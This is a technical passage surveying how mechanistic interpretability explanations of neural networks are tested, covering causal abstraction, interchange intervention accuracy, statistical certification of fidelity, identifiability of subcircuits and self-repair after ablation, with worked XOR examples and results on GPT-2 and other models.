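The strength of the test depends on which interventions it allows. If the researcher can choose only the input, and the proxy has only an input and an output variable, the commuting condition requires only that the two models give the same outputs, which is observational faithfulness. In theories that treat the input as given from outside, the only allowed intervention in this case is the empty one.

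Geiger and colleagues place LIME, an explanation method, in this category. LIME fits a simple model to a network's outputs on inputs close to the one being explained, so two networks with the same outputs but different inner workings receive the same explanation. Even a decision tree with many internal steps counts as a two-variable proxy, because LIME never compares those steps with anything in the network. An interchange intervention is just as weak a test when the base and the source are the same input, because the swap changes nothing and the test checks only the ordinary output.

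The standard ablation test of a subcircuit is a slightly stronger square. Geiger and colleagues describe it with a proxy that has an input, an output and an on-off switch. While the switch is off, the proxy outputs whatever the full network would. Turning it on represents ablating every connection outside the subcircuit, and the proxy then outputs the behaviour the subcircuit is supposed to preserve. This square commutes exactly when the subcircuit still produces that behaviour with everything else ablated.

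The proxy in this test has no variable for anything inside the subcircuit. For the subcircuit of A, B and C in the four-node network, the whole test is to set D to zero and check the answers on the four ordinary inputs. Both this subcircuit and the subcircuit of A, D and C pass, so the square with one switch, like output matching, does not distinguish between them.

Causal scrubbing is a more elaborate ablation method that also replaces activations inside the subcircuit. The replacements come from other inputs, chosen so that the relevant variable in a proposed algorithm has the same value. If the algorithm is right, these replacements shouldn't matter. Geiger and colleagues nevertheless describe the method with the same three-variable proxy. The researcher uses the algorithm to choose replacement inputs but never edits it, so the method doesn't test the algorithm's predictions about what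 happens when one of its variables changes.

### Does "the same node" mean the same thing in both?

A subcircuit seems to avoid the difficulty of finding ω, because its nodes are also nodes of the network. The usual choice is to intervene on the same node in both and give it the same value. This choice is natural because Beckers and Halpern's rule for deriving ω produces the same map when τ copies the activations of the nodes that the subcircuit keeps and ignores the rest.

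The rule also covers nodes that the subcircuit leaves out. Setting an excluded node to some value leaves the kept nodes free to take any values, so the intervention translates to "do nothing" in the subcircuit. For the square to commute, the network and the subcircuit must respond in the same way to an in-circuit intervention, and the kept part of the network must behave the same with or without an out-of-circuit intervention.

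The subcircuit of A, B and C in the four-node network fails on both counts, even if we compare only the yes-or-no answers.

| Edit to the network | Input | Network's answer | Matching edit to the subcircuit | Subcircuit's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 1) | no | None | no |
| B set to 0 | (1, 1) | no | B set to 0 | yes |
| D set to 1 | (1, 0) | no | None | yes |
| B and D set to 0 | (1, 1) | yes | B set to 0 | yes |

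The last row suggests another intervention map, which matches the subcircuit's B with B and D together in the network and excludes edits that change only one of those two. Under this map, the subcircuit gives the right answer after every edit to A, B or both that uses values from ordinary inputs. It therefore passes the test with this map, although it failed with the earlier one.

Which map is right depends on what the explanation claims. If it claims that the network computes XOR through A and B and that D doesn't matter, the same-node map is the fair test, and the claim is false. If the subcircuit is only meant as a smaller model of the computation, in which one node may represent two, the joint map is reasonable. A report that a subcircuit passed an intervention test is therefore incomplete unless it also states which map the test used.

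The values may need translating as well as the nodes. Ablating part of a network can change the range of activations in the remaining nodes. For example, a value of 2 may be ordinary for a node in the full network but never occur in the same node of the subcircuit. Setting both nodes to 2 then pushes only the subcircuit's node outside its usual range.

A node is not the only unit that a variable in the explanation could match. Sun and Toneva (2026) point out in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* that we can change the coordinates of a circuit's hidden variables and adjust the functions that use them without changing the circuit's output. They add that a pair of models can have several valid alignments. So there is no special reason to choose the nodes that a programmer happened to define.

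Sun and Toneva also use abstraction to compare networks whose algorithms nobody has identified. They count two interpretations as equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. In practice, they test this by making variants of each network, changing only parts that don't affect its behaviour, and comparing the variants' activations. They tried it on hand-coded networks that check whether ten numbers are a rearrangement of 1 to 10. Four of the algorithms sorted the numbers and two counted them. Average similarity, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.43 among the sorting algorithms and 0.01 between the sorting and counting ones. The method can suggest that an explanation of one network also applies to another, but it doesn't provide the explanation.

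### Checking one step at a time

So far each square has covered a complete run of the network, but one can also check each step separately. Computer scientists have long done something similar with programs. In abstract interpretation, an analyst replaces exact values with coarser ones, such as a number with its sign, and can then work out that the product of two negative numbers is positive without knowing either number. The shortcut is sound if multiplying the numbers and then taking the sign gives the same result as taking the signs first and then combining them. Geiger and colleagues show that abstract interpretation is a special case of constructive abstraction.

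*Causal Abstractions, Categorically Unified* (Englberger and Dhami, 2025) builds its definition from small squares of this kind. The paper uses category theory, the mathematics of composing maps, but the main idea doesn't require it. Each proxy variable has a mechanism that computes it from the variables before it. For each mechanism, one route runs the matching part of the network and then translates the result, while the other translates the inputs and then runs the proxy's mechanism. The square commutes if both routes always agree.

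In the three-node XOR network, the square for the final answer has six cases, because A can be 0, 1 or 2 and B can be 0 or 1.

| A | B | Network's logit and answer | P | Q | Algorithm's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −0.6, no | false | false | no |
| 1 | 0 | 0.4, yes | true | false | yes |
| 2 | 0 | 1.4, yes | true | false | yes |
| 0 | 1 | −2.6, no | false | true | no |
| 1 | 1 | −1.6, no | true | true | no |
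| 2 | 1 | −0.6, no | true | true | no |

Ordinary inputs produce only three of these combinations (0 and 0, 1 and 0, and 2 and 1), and the other three require an intervention. The squares for P and Q also commute, as the four inputs show. We can join the small squares along their shared edges, so that the translated output of one becomes the translated input of the next. If all the small squares commute, the whole diagram does too, and the algorithm correctly predicts the result of any combination of these edits. Englberger and Dhami prove that, when each proxy variable has its own group of network variables, checking the mechanisms is equivalent to checking all the interventions.

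Their structure map runs in the opposite direction to ω, taking each piece of the proxy's graph to the part of the network it stands for. They show that two operations produce every graph that can serve as a valid simplification. One merges two nodes. The other deletes a node and connects its inputs directly to the node it feeds. Deletion isn't allowed if the node feeds two nodes, because the simplified graph would lose the common cause that links them.

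The categorical approach is older than its use in interpretability. *Abstraction between Structural Causal Models* (2022) reviews two earlier versions, one by Rischel and Weichwald and one by Otsuka and Saigo. A more recent account, *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (2026), puts a condition on ω that resembles the order condition of Rubenstein and colleagues. Translating a combination of two edits must give the same result as translating each edit and then combining the translations.

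Englberger and Dhami also loosen the requirement that each variable has its own separate part of the network. Suppose a network stores three concepts as three directions in a two-dimensional space of activations. The directions can't all be at right angles, so changing one concept changes at least one other. A proxy with three independent variables would allow combinations that the network can't represent. Beckers and Halpern conjectured that, apart from minor technical exceptions, every strong abstraction is also constructive. Englberger and Dhami say that their looser framework can describe strong abstractions that aren't constructive.

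## How is agreement measured when the diagram commutes only roughly?

An explanation passes the commuting-square test only if the square commutes for every intervention, and explanations of trained networks rarely pass. Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern (2019), in *Approximate Causal Abstraction*, point out that most scientific models are also inexact. The ideal gas law is slightly wrong about every real gas but very useful for predicting its behavior. An approximate explanation of a network can also be useful if we know how accurate it is.

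### Turning the square into a score

Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, gives a definition that covers many of the scores in use. A researcher first states how to sample inputs and how to sample interventions. The second rule is the intervention distribution. For each sampled input and intervention, the researcher runs the network and the proxy with matching edits and records their disagreement as a number from 0 to 1. The interventional risk, R, is the expected disagreement, and fidelity, F, is what remains:

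R = E[d(network's outcome, proxy's outcome)]

F = 1 − R

Suppose the interventions are interchange interventions, and d is 0 when the two answers match and 1 when they don't. Then F is the interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), the share of swaps after which the proxy gives the same answer as the network.

The four-node XOR network, where D is a copy of B, is a small example. We assign the algorithm's variable Q ("both inputs are 1") to B alone and try every combination of a base input and a source input for B.

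| Base | Source | Network's answer | Algorithm's answer | Swaps that agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | any | no | no | 4 of 4 |
| (1, 0) or (0, 1) | (1, 1) | no | no | 2 of 2 |
| (1, 0) or (0, 1) | any other | yes | yes | 6 of 6 |
| (1, 1) | (1, 1) | no | no | 1 of 1 |
| (1, 1) | any other | no | yes | 0 of 3 |

If all 16 swaps are equally likely, the IIA is 13/16, or about 0.81, and the risk is 0.19. If half the bases are (1, 1), the IIA drops to 0.625. If no base is (1, 1), the IIA rises to 1. The network and the explanation are the same in all three cases, so an IIA means little without its intervention distribution.

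IIA also depends only on the answer the algorithm gives after a swap, not on the algorithm's variables or graph, as Muratore and Mathis (2026) note in *Programmable Semantic Interventions*. Their method therefore does without the algorithm. The researcher lists the possible answers and states which one each swap should produce, and a search then finds a part of the network's activations that behaves this way. On a standard benchmark, this did about as well as methods that need a full algorithm, given the same data and training budget. A high IIA is therefore good evidence about the effect of swapping one variable, but weaker evidence about the rest of the algorithm.

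Right-or-wrong scoring also gives no credit for near misses. Suppose the proxy predicts that a swap will change the answer from C to A. In the network, the swap raises the probability of A from 0.05 to 0.45, but C remains the most likely answer at 0.50. IIA scores this as a complete failure. A graded score, such as the divergence between probability distributions that Muratore and Mathis use in training, gives partial credit.

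### The average and the worst case

Beckers and colleagues begin by measuring the distance between the proxy states that the two routes around the square reach, for every input and every allowed intervention. They take the largest distance, which is a stricter measure than the average. If the largest distance is at most α, the proxy is an α-approximate abstraction. When α is zero, this is the same as the exact definition.

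Geiger and colleagues treat the average and the maximum as two settings of one general formula. In their example, a detailed model adds whole numbers, a simple model adds only multiples of ten, and rounding down translates from the first to the second. For 17 + 25, adding and then rounding gives 40, while rounding and then adding gives 30. The error is 10 when the last digits add up to ten or more, which happens 45% of the time, and 0 otherwise. The average error is therefore 4.5, and the maximum is 10.

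The worst-case error matters to someone who needs a guarantee, but sampling can't establish it, because an untested intervention may have a larger error. The worst case can also depend on interventions that nobody cares about. Beckers and colleagues give the example of setting a room to 70°F by superheating one corner and freezing the rest so that the average is right. A model of room temperature would predict the effects badly, but few people would consider that a flaw in the model.

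They therefore propose a measure between the two extremes. For each edit to the simple model, they average the error over the inputs and over the ways of carrying out the edit, weighting each way by its likelihood. They then take the largest of these averages. In the XOR example, setting Q to true never causes an error, while setting it to false causes one on a quarter of the inputs. With right-or-wrong scoring, this measure is 0.25, compared with an average of 0.19 and a worst case of 1. They also define a version for people who don't mind small errors, which measures how often the error reaches a chosen size.

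All of these measures need a distance between outcomes. Beckers and colleagues let the user choose it, since one researcher may care about errors in a person's predicted height and another may not. *Compositional Abstraction Error and a Category of Causal Models* (2021) objects that researchers must then decide how important the high-level variables are when they have only just invented them. It proposes a measure from information theory that avoids this choice, for cases where nobody yet knows what the simple model will be used for. Most interpretability experiments avoid much of the problem by comparing only the outputs.

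### How many interventions are enough?

A fidelity score from a sample is only an estimate. If the researcher fixes the number of interventions, n, in advance, a standard result called Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of error:

margin = √(ln(2/δ) / 2n)

Here δ is the accepted chance of being wrong. With 1,000 interventions and a δ of 5%, the estimate is within 0.043 of the true value at least 95% of the time.

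This guarantee holds for one look at the data, at a sample size chosen beforehand, but researchers often check results as they arrive. Suppose someone checks after every 100 interventions and stops as soon as the whole interval lies above 0.90. Each check is another chance for a lucky run to push the interval above 0.90 and end the experiment, so the chance of a false claim can be well above 5%.

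A confidence sequence solves this problem. It provides an interval for every sample size, and with 95% probability all of these intervals contain the true value. The researcher can therefore check the results at any time and stop for any reason. The simplest construction divides the 5% error probability, δ, among all possible sample sizes. Sample size n gets 6δ/(π²n²), and these shares add up to δ. The resulting intervals are wider than those for a sample size fixed in advance, with a margin of 0.095 after 1,000 interventions instead of 0.043.

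Asiaee also uses a more efficient construction based on betting. For each possible value of the risk, imagine a gambler who starts with one dollar and bets at fair odds that the true value is different. If the value is correct, the gambler has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20 dollars, so we can reject any value against which the gambler reaches 20. When nearly every intervention gives the same result, the gambler reaches 20 dollars quickly against wrong values, and the interval shrinks fast. In Asiaee's experiments, this reduced the number of runs needed to certify a score by a factor of 10 to 30.

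To compare two proxies, Asiaee recommends running both on the same inputs with the same interventions and analysing the difference on each. This pairing cancels much of the variation that arises because some interventions are hard for any proxy. A researcher who picks the best of many candidates also has to widen the confidence intervals, for example by dividing δ by the number of candidates.

Researchers may also want to concentrate on interventions that look likely to fail. This would normally bias the score, but Asiaee corrects for it by giving less weight to the interventions that the search picks more often. The estimate stays valid, but the search didn't save time. Proving that a weak proxy's fidelity was below 0.70 took a median of 118 runs when the search learned from past failures and 88 with ordinary sampling. Certifying that a borderline proxy's fidelity was above 0.90 took medians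 of 3,800 and 1,217 runs, respectively. Each median comes from only five repetitions.

### Mild interventions let weak proxies pass

Asiaee applied these methods to a network that recognises handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset with over 98% accuracy. The proxies were smaller networks that kept 256 of the 512 units in the second hidden layer. Hard pruning zeroed the other units. Learned merging used fitted linear maps to merge them into the remaining ones. Variance-based pruning removed the units whose activations varied least, and random pruning removed units at random.

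Each test took two images and, in both the network and the proxy, replaced some of the retained units' values for one image with their values for the other. A swap probability of 0.5 changed about 128 of the 256 units, and a probability of 0.1 changed about 26.

| Method | Fidelity, half swapped | Fidelity, a tenth swapped | Runs to certify 0.90, a tenth swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard pruning | 0.105 | not certified | not certified |
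| Random pruning | 0.521 | 0.954 | 249 |
| Learned merging | 0.559 | 0.984 | 93 |
| Variance-based pruning | 0.689 | 0.990 | 64 |

When half the units were swapped, no method came near 0.90, and hard pruning did about as well as guessing among ten digits. When a tenth were swapped, three of the four methods passed. One was random pruning, which chooses units without considering which ones matter, and it scored less than four points below the best method.

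The likely reason is that swapping a few units seldom changes the network's answer. The test is then not much harder than matching outputs on ordinary images, which a network with half its units missing can often do. A fidelity of 0.95 may therefore come from a good proxy or from a weak test. Strong interventions, such as a half-and-half mixture of two images' activations, put the network in a state it never reaches by itself, and researchers disagree about whether such tests are fair. Asiaee recommends reporting results for both weak and strong interventions.

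The choice of distance also matters more when more units are swapped. Right-or-wrong scoring and two graded measures gave statistically indistinguishable fidelities, between 0.94 and 0.99, when up to a fifth of the units were swapped. When half were swapped, right-or-wrong scoring gave 0.674 and a measure based on the whole probability distribution gave 0.578, and their intervals didn't overlap.

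In a paired comparison with half the units swapped, learned merging disagreed with the network 3.3 percentage points less often than random pruning. Whether this difference was conclusive depended on the confidence sequence used. The simpler one had a margin of 6.7 points, which was too wide to establish which method was better. The betting version had a margin of 1.6 points, which was narrow enough to favour merging.

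Which method is more faithful also depends on the size of the proxy. With only 64 units kept and a tenth swapped, learned merging scored 0.929 and variance-based pruning 0.633.

### Recovery inside one network

Asiaee also tested circuits for the name task in GPT-2 small, where the model has to pick the right name to end a sentence. The score here is recovery, which measures how far activation patching restores the normal answer when some attention heads' activations from a normal prompt replace those from a corrupted one. With g as the logit for the right name minus the logit for the wrong one, recovery is:

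(g after patching − g corrupted) / (g normal − g corrupted)

If g is 3 on the normal prompt, −1 on the corrupted one and 2.8 after patching, the patch has recovered 3.8/4, or 95%, of the gap. Recovery below 0% counts as 0% and recovery above 100% counts as 100%, so a patch that recovers 150% of the gap gets the same score as one that recovers exactly 100%.

A circuit of 3 heads had an average recovery of 0.964, and the full circuit of 13 heads had 0.972. With the betting method, both passed 0.90 after about 100 runs. After 2,000 runs, the margins were about 0.005, so the two intervals overlapped slightly. Recovery with 3 heads is already so high that it gives little reason to prefer either circuit.

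These recovery figures measure something different from the MNIST fidelities. Fidelity compares two models and is low when the proxy's prediction is wrong, whereas recovery involves only GPT-2. High recovery means that the heads carry enough information to restore the answer. It doesn't show what they compute, or whether the circuit run alone would respond to an edit as GPT-2 does. The same statistical methods can give a margin of error for either measure, but Asiaee states that they can't establish whether a proxy captures the right causal structure.

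### What a single average hides

In the XOR example, an IIA of 0.81 could suggest an explanation that is slightly unreliable everywhere. In fact it is perfect on three bases and fails on the fourth whenever the swap should change Q. Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Bucketing the Good Apples*, developed a way to find such patterns in larger models. It has four steps:

1. Choose a task and keep only the inputs that the network answers correctly.
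2. Find a part of the network that may represent a variable in the proposed algorithm.
3. Link two inputs if swapping in either direction gives the predicted result, and search for a large group in which at least 98% of pairs are linked. This group is a bucket.
4. Train a classifier to predict which bucket a new input belongs to.

Li and colleagues first tried it on a GPT-2 model trained to compute "(o₁ and o₂) or o₃", where each o is a true-or-false comparison between two tokens. One location in the seventh layer held o₃, but it had an IIA of about 0.78 when tested as the location of the final answer. In nearly all the inputs in the main bucket, "o₁ and o₂" was false, so the final answer was the same as o₃. They then added a variable for "o₁ and o₂" and repeated the procedure, which eventually recovered the whole formula. It also ruled out "(o₁ or o₃) and (o₂ or o₃)", which always gives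 the same answer by different steps.

One explanation tested on Gemma-2-2B describes how the model finds a name in a list. The prompt contains ten statements like "John fills a cup with beer" and then asks who filled a cup. According to the explanation, the model works out the position of the right statement and uses it to look up the name. Only 24% of input pairs were linked. The bucket consisted mostly of questions about the first three statements and the last one, so the explanation worked near the ends of the list and failed in the middle. On new inputs selected by a simple rule based on those four positions, the IIA was 90%. Selecting inputs with a classifier that used the model's internal features raised it to 98%.

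The third test looked for a part of Llama-3.1-8B that represents the language spoken in a city. The overall IIA was 14.3%, but it was about 98% within a bucket of mostly English-speaking cities and within a bucket of mostly Spanish-speaking ones.

The 98% for Llama is limited evidence because the search accepts only groups in which at least 98% of pairs are linked, which guarantees a high score on the inputs it searched. The test is also weak if English is the language of every city in a bucket, because each swap then replaces English with English and the explanation predicts no change. The three inputs that work in the XOR example have the same weakness, because Q is false on all of them and every swap replaces a 0 with a 0. The Gemma result is stronger on both counts, because it holds for new inputs and the bucket contains several positions, so many of the swaps should change the answer.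 Li and colleagues conclude that the Llama component separates a few groups of languages and doesn't represent language in general.

The method needs a proposed explanation to start from, and so far it has been tried mainly on explanations with a single variable. It also drops the inputs that the network gets wrong, so the result doesn't cover the network's mistakes, which may be what an auditor most wants to understand.

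### Checking replacement models by perturbation

For many behaviours of a large language model, nobody has an algorithm to test. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) instead trained a more readable substitute for the model's multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which are its blocks of ordinary neurons. This substitute, called a cross-layer transcoder, imitates the MLPs' outputs using millions of features, of which only a few are active at once. Many features have a recognisable meaning, such as "a number ending in 6". Researchers replace the MLPs with the transcoder to get a replacement model, then look for circuits among its features.

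The obvious check is whether the two models give the same output. The best replacement for an 18-layer model chose the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. The test left out the easiest cases by using only prompts that the original got right with less than 80% confidence. In November 2026, Barez and colleagues still put the figure for full replacement at about 50%. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) reports much higher agreement, 98.7%, on prompts from its own tasks, using a model with 0.6 billion parameters.

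To study a single prompt, Ameisen and colleagues build a local replacement model. They fix the attention patterns at their values in the original model and add back whatever the transcoder missed at each layer. The outputs and activations then match the original model's exactly on that prompt. This match doesn't show whether the two models work in the same way, because the corrections would force it even if the transcoder were poor.

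Researchers test the explanation by changing a feature in the original model, often to the negative of its usual value, and checking whether later features and the output change as the replacement model predicts. Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, normally completes "36+59=" with 95. When researchers suppressed the features for the final 6, it answered 98, which has the right last digit for 9 + 9. When they suppressed the features for the final 9, the same reasoning predicts 92, since 6 + 6 ends in 2, but the model answered 91.

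Across many features, the predicted influence of one feature on another had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect of removing the first, so the explanation is fairly good at sorting strong influences from weak ones. A more demanding test compared the downstream effects of making the same change in the local replacement model and in the original model. One layer later, the two effects had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction, and a normalised squared error of about 0.4. The errors grew considerably over further layers, where the predicted direction became gradually less accurate and the predicted size could become very wrong. Larger transcoders did slightly worse on direction and clearly worse on size, although they were better at matching the original model's output.

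Ameisen and colleagues call their validation of individual circuits very coarse. They usually change several features at once and look only at the direction of the effect. They also try the change at different layers and report the layer with the largest effect. This can show that a predicted effect exists somewhere in the model, but not how often the replacement model's predictions are right. They also keep the attention patterns fixed, so the tests miss any effect of the changes on attention.

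Perturbation still provides evidence that output matching can't. As *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) points out, a perturbation test takes its features from the transcoder but measures their effect in the original model. If the transcoder misrepresents the original model, its predictions of that effect will tend to fail.

Even a successful intervention can leave the mechanism uncertain. Anthropic reported that a model writing rhyming verse chooses its rhyme word in advance, with features for that word active at the line break. *Planning or Improvisation?* (2026) repeated Anthropic's intervention on open models of up to 2.6 billion parameters. The original report gave neither the strength of the edits nor the baseline probabilities, so the replication required new settings. It reproduced the shape of the published curve, which shows how the effect depends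 on where the edit is made, but none of its probes found features for the planned word at the line break.

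## When can interventions single out one subcircuit?

Two subcircuits can do equally well on an intervention test. An intervention helps to choose between them only if they predict different outcomes. If both predict "yes", the network's output matches both predictions or neither. Whether a set of tests can single out one subcircuit therefore depends on the other candidates as well as on the network.

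*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) turns this idea into a definition. (The title refers to a brain-imaging study in which a standard analysis found apparent responses to photographs in a dead fish.) The paper describes an interpretability task by three choices:

- the queries, with a weight for each. A query can be about the network's output on an ordinary input or its output after an intervention.
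- the class of candidates that the researcher is willing to consider, such as all subcircuits of the network.
- the error measure, which compares a candidate's answer with the network's.

The risk of a candidate is its expected error over the queries, as in Asiaee's interventional risk, but here we compare the risks of many candidates. The task is identifiable if exactly one candidate has the lowest risk, ignoring any differences the researcher has declared unimportant. With a larger sample, we can estimate each risk more precisely, but exact ties remain.

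### Two pathways that copy the input

The paper's own example has one input, X, which is 0 or 1:

A = X

B = X

Y = A or B

Y is 1 if at least one of A and B is 1, so the network outputs X. The four candidate subcircuits are the empty one, {A}, {B} and {A, B}. We run a subcircuit by setting the nodes it leaves out to 0, and intervening on those nodes has no effect.

On ordinary inputs, {A}, {B} and {A, B} all output X, so all three have zero risk. The empty circuit always outputs 0 and is wrong whenever X is 1. Choosing the smallest circuit that works discards {A, B}, the only candidate that contains both pathways, and leaves {A} and {B} tied. Swapping the labels A and B turns {A} into {B} but doesn't change the network or its ordinary outputs, so any score that ignores the labels must be the same for both.

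Interventions on A and B break the three-way tie.

| Intervention | X | Network | Empty | {A} | {B} | {A, B} |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| do(A = 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| do(A = 0) | 1 | 1 | 0 (wrong) | 0 (wrong) | 1 | 1 |
| do(A = 1) | 0 | 1 | 0 (wrong) | 1 | 0 (wrong) | 1 |
| do(A = 1) | 1 | 1 | 0 (wrong) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| do(B = 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| do(B = 0) | 1 | 1 | 0 (wrong) | 1 | 0 (wrong) | 1 |
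| do(B = 1) | 0 | 1 | 0 (wrong) | 0 (wrong) | 1 | 1 |
| do(B = 1) | 1 | 1 | 0 (wrong) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Errors | | | 6 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 0 of 8 |

If all eight cases have equal weight, {A} and {B} each have a risk of 0.25, the empty circuit has 0.75 and {A, B} has zero. The task is now identifiable. The circuit {A} makes two mistakes. It predicts that turning A off will turn the output off, but B keeps it on. It also predicts that turning B on will do nothing. The circuit {B} makes the same two mistakes with the labels reversed, so {A} and {B} are still tied. The interventions don't favor either pathway because both are real.

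Only four of the eight cases help to choose among the three circuits that tied on ordinary inputs, because the other four set a node to the value it already has. The choice also depends on how the cases are weighted. If a researcher tests only do(A = 1), {A} and {A, B} both have zero error while {B} makes an error, so B looks dispensable. {A, B} is the single best candidate only if some weight falls on a case that {A} gets wrong and some on a case that {B} gets wrong.

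### Adding queries

Once a query rules out a candidate as exactly right, adding more queries cannot restore it. Let Z(Q) be the set of candidates that are exactly right on every query in Q, and let Q′ be any set of queries that contains Q. Then Z(Q′) is a subset of Z(Q), because a candidate that is exactly right on every query in Q′ is also exactly right on every query in Q. In the example, adding the interventions shrinks the set from three candidates to one.

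Extra queries can't increase the number of best candidates if some candidate answers every query exactly, because the best candidates are then the exact ones. If no candidate does, the number can grow. Suppose {A, B} isn't in the class. If the only query is do(A = 1) on X = 0, {A} is the single best candidate. If we use all eight cases, {A} and {B} tie with two errors each. The extra queries rule out the only exact candidate, which is consistent with the proof, but they raise the number of best candidates from one to two. Explanations of trained networks usually make some errors, so a researcher can't assume that more tests will leave fewer best candidates.

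When some candidate is exactly right, researchers can turn a tie into a unique answer by dropping candidates, but not by dropping queries. For example, a researcher who considers only {A} will always find that {A} is best. *The Dead Salmons* treats restricting the candidates as an assumption that researchers should report. If a tie remains, the paper recommends reporting every tied candidate. For the two-pathway network tested on ordinary inputs, the right conclusion is that either pathway would be enough.

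### Causes that ablation misses

When X is 1, A and B overdetermine the output, because each is enough to produce it without the other. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, illustrates the difficulty with an example from philosophy. Suzy and Billy throw rocks that hit a bottle at the same moment, and the bottle would still have broken if only one of them had thrown. If a cause is something without which the effect wouldn't have happened, neither child's throw caused the bottle to break. Removing one component at a time relies on this definition of a cause. In the two-pathway network, removing only A or only B leaves the output unchanged, so the search finds no cause.

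In preemption, one cause produces the effect before a backup cause can. Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's arrives first and breaks it, but Billy's would have broken it a moment later. In a network, one component produces the behavior while a backup stays inactive, and the backup takes over if the main component is removed. Mueller expects ablating one component at a time to find the main component and miss the backup. This is true only if the backup is imperfect, because with a perfect backup, ablating the main component wouldn't change the output.

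Mueller recommends turning components on as well as off. Turning A off when X is 1 has no effect, but turning it on when X is 0 changes the output. If Y were "A and B" instead, turning either node off when X is 1 would change the output, but turning on only one of them when X is 0 would not.

*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) used this difference to sort the connections in GPT-2 small. It labelled a connection OR if it mattered only when its normal value was restored in a corrupted run, and AND if it mattered only when it was corrupted in a normal run. On the name task, OR connections into the same component mostly came from parts with the same function, whereas AND connections came from parts with different functions.

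The smallest faithful circuit needs only one connection from each OR group, and it doesn't matter which. This helps explain why discovery methods return different circuits from different random starts. The circuits varied less when the search used both kinds of test, although they weren't noticeably more faithful. The labels are approximate, because they depend on how many connections each kind of test keeps.

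In 2024 Mueller noted that nobody had yet shown simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model. Usually the effects of several components add up, so removing any one of them has a measurable effect. The three-connection path in GPT-2 described earlier comes closer to overdetermination, since the model hardly depended on any one of its connections, but a backup that takes over when a connection is removed could also explain this.

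### What happens after an ablation

Compensation makes ablation results hard to interpret even when a network has no perfect backup. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied factual recall in a language model with 7 billion parameters. They measured how much each layer added directly to the logit of the model's top answer, and how far that logit fell when they ablated the layer. For most layers, the fall was smaller than the direct contribution. One would expect it to be at least as large, since later layers also lose whatever information they took from the ablated one.

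Ablating one attention layer often made a later attention layer contribute more. It also made some late MLP layers, which normally push down the logit of the top answer, push it down less. In the middle of the network, the two effects together made up for about 70% of the loss caused by the ablation. The model's developers hadn't used dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, so dropout can't be necessary for this compensation.

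In a toy model from the same paper, compensation completely hides a component's contribution. Let u be the input, x a copy of u, and y = x + f the output, where f is 0 when x equals u and f is u otherwise. If u is 3, then normally x is 3, f is 0 and y is 3. If we set x to 0, f becomes 3 and y is still 3. Ablating x therefore has no effect on y, although x normally supplies the whole output.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, ablated single attention heads on ordinary training text and found that the rest of the model compensated, across several model families. The compensation was usually partial and varied greatly between prompts, and it sometimes exceeded the loss. They traced part of it to LayerNorm, which rescales a model's activations, and part to small groups of neurons.

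Researchers have since disagreed about whether the compensating parts are idle until other parts are damaged. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) re-examines the name task in GPT-2 small, where three attention heads are mainly responsible for writing the right name and earlier research had identified eight backups. Removing the three main heads lowered the right name's lead over the wrong one only from 2.57 to 2.29 logits. Removing all eleven heads did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects.

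Gong and colleagues prove that measurements of single components in the intact model can't always distinguish an idle backup from an irrelevant part. Their method ablates each head twice, once with the main heads present and once without them, and ranks the heads by how much their effect grows. It ranked a known backup above another head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best measure taken on the intact model. The figure was only 40% when other trios of heads that did similar damage were removed instead, so the result depended on which heads were missing. Evidence from other mechanisms is weaker, because the method's ranking agreed with a separate measure of repair in 11 of 12 cases but the average correlation was only 0.12.

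Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that compensating parts don't switch on at all. They had four language models judge statements true or false, and found one or two neurons in each model that carried more than half of the verdict. Instead of deleting these neurons, they changed them by degrees. On their scale, a dose λ of 1 is a neuron's normal value, −1 is its value on a matching statement with the opposite verdict, and 0 is halfway between. Within this range, the contribution of a later component to the right verdict roughly follows a straight line:

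contribution = own + γλ

Suppose own is 1 and γ is −2. The component normally contributes −1, so it works against the verdict. At the halfway point it contributes 1. The component follows the same rule throughout, but someone who compared only these two states might think that a backup had become active. Of 81 components, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative. Lines fitted at three doses predicted the responses at two others with a median error of 9% of each component's range.

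An ordinary ablation can also be uneven on this scale. Suppose a neuron's activation is 4 on a true statement and 2 on the matching false one. Setting it to 0 is a dose of −3 on the true statement, far past the opposite verdict, but a dose of +3 on the false statement, which strengthens the signal the ablation was meant to remove.

Ahmad and colleagues studied one task at one answer position, so the rule may not hold generally. But the rule also fitted seven of the ten heads they could test in GPT-2's name circuit, and all seven had negative slopes. Gong and colleagues' figures suggest something similar, since the eight backups already added 0.57 to the right name's lead before anyone removed the main heads. If compensation is part of the normal computation, a proxy that includes the compensating parts could predict it, and an ablation would count against a subcircuit that leaves them out.

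The same dependence between components affects activation patching. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) show in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* that a component's patching effect also includes how its influence depends on the state of other components. In GPT-2's name circuit, this hid some components and exaggerated the role of others.

Some circuits have no obvious backup. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a search for circuits that represent whether something is alive. After removing the circuit from each of four models, the researchers ran the same discovery method again and found almost nothing that could perform the same function. The method could still have missed a backup spread thinly over many connections.

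### Choosing the next intervention

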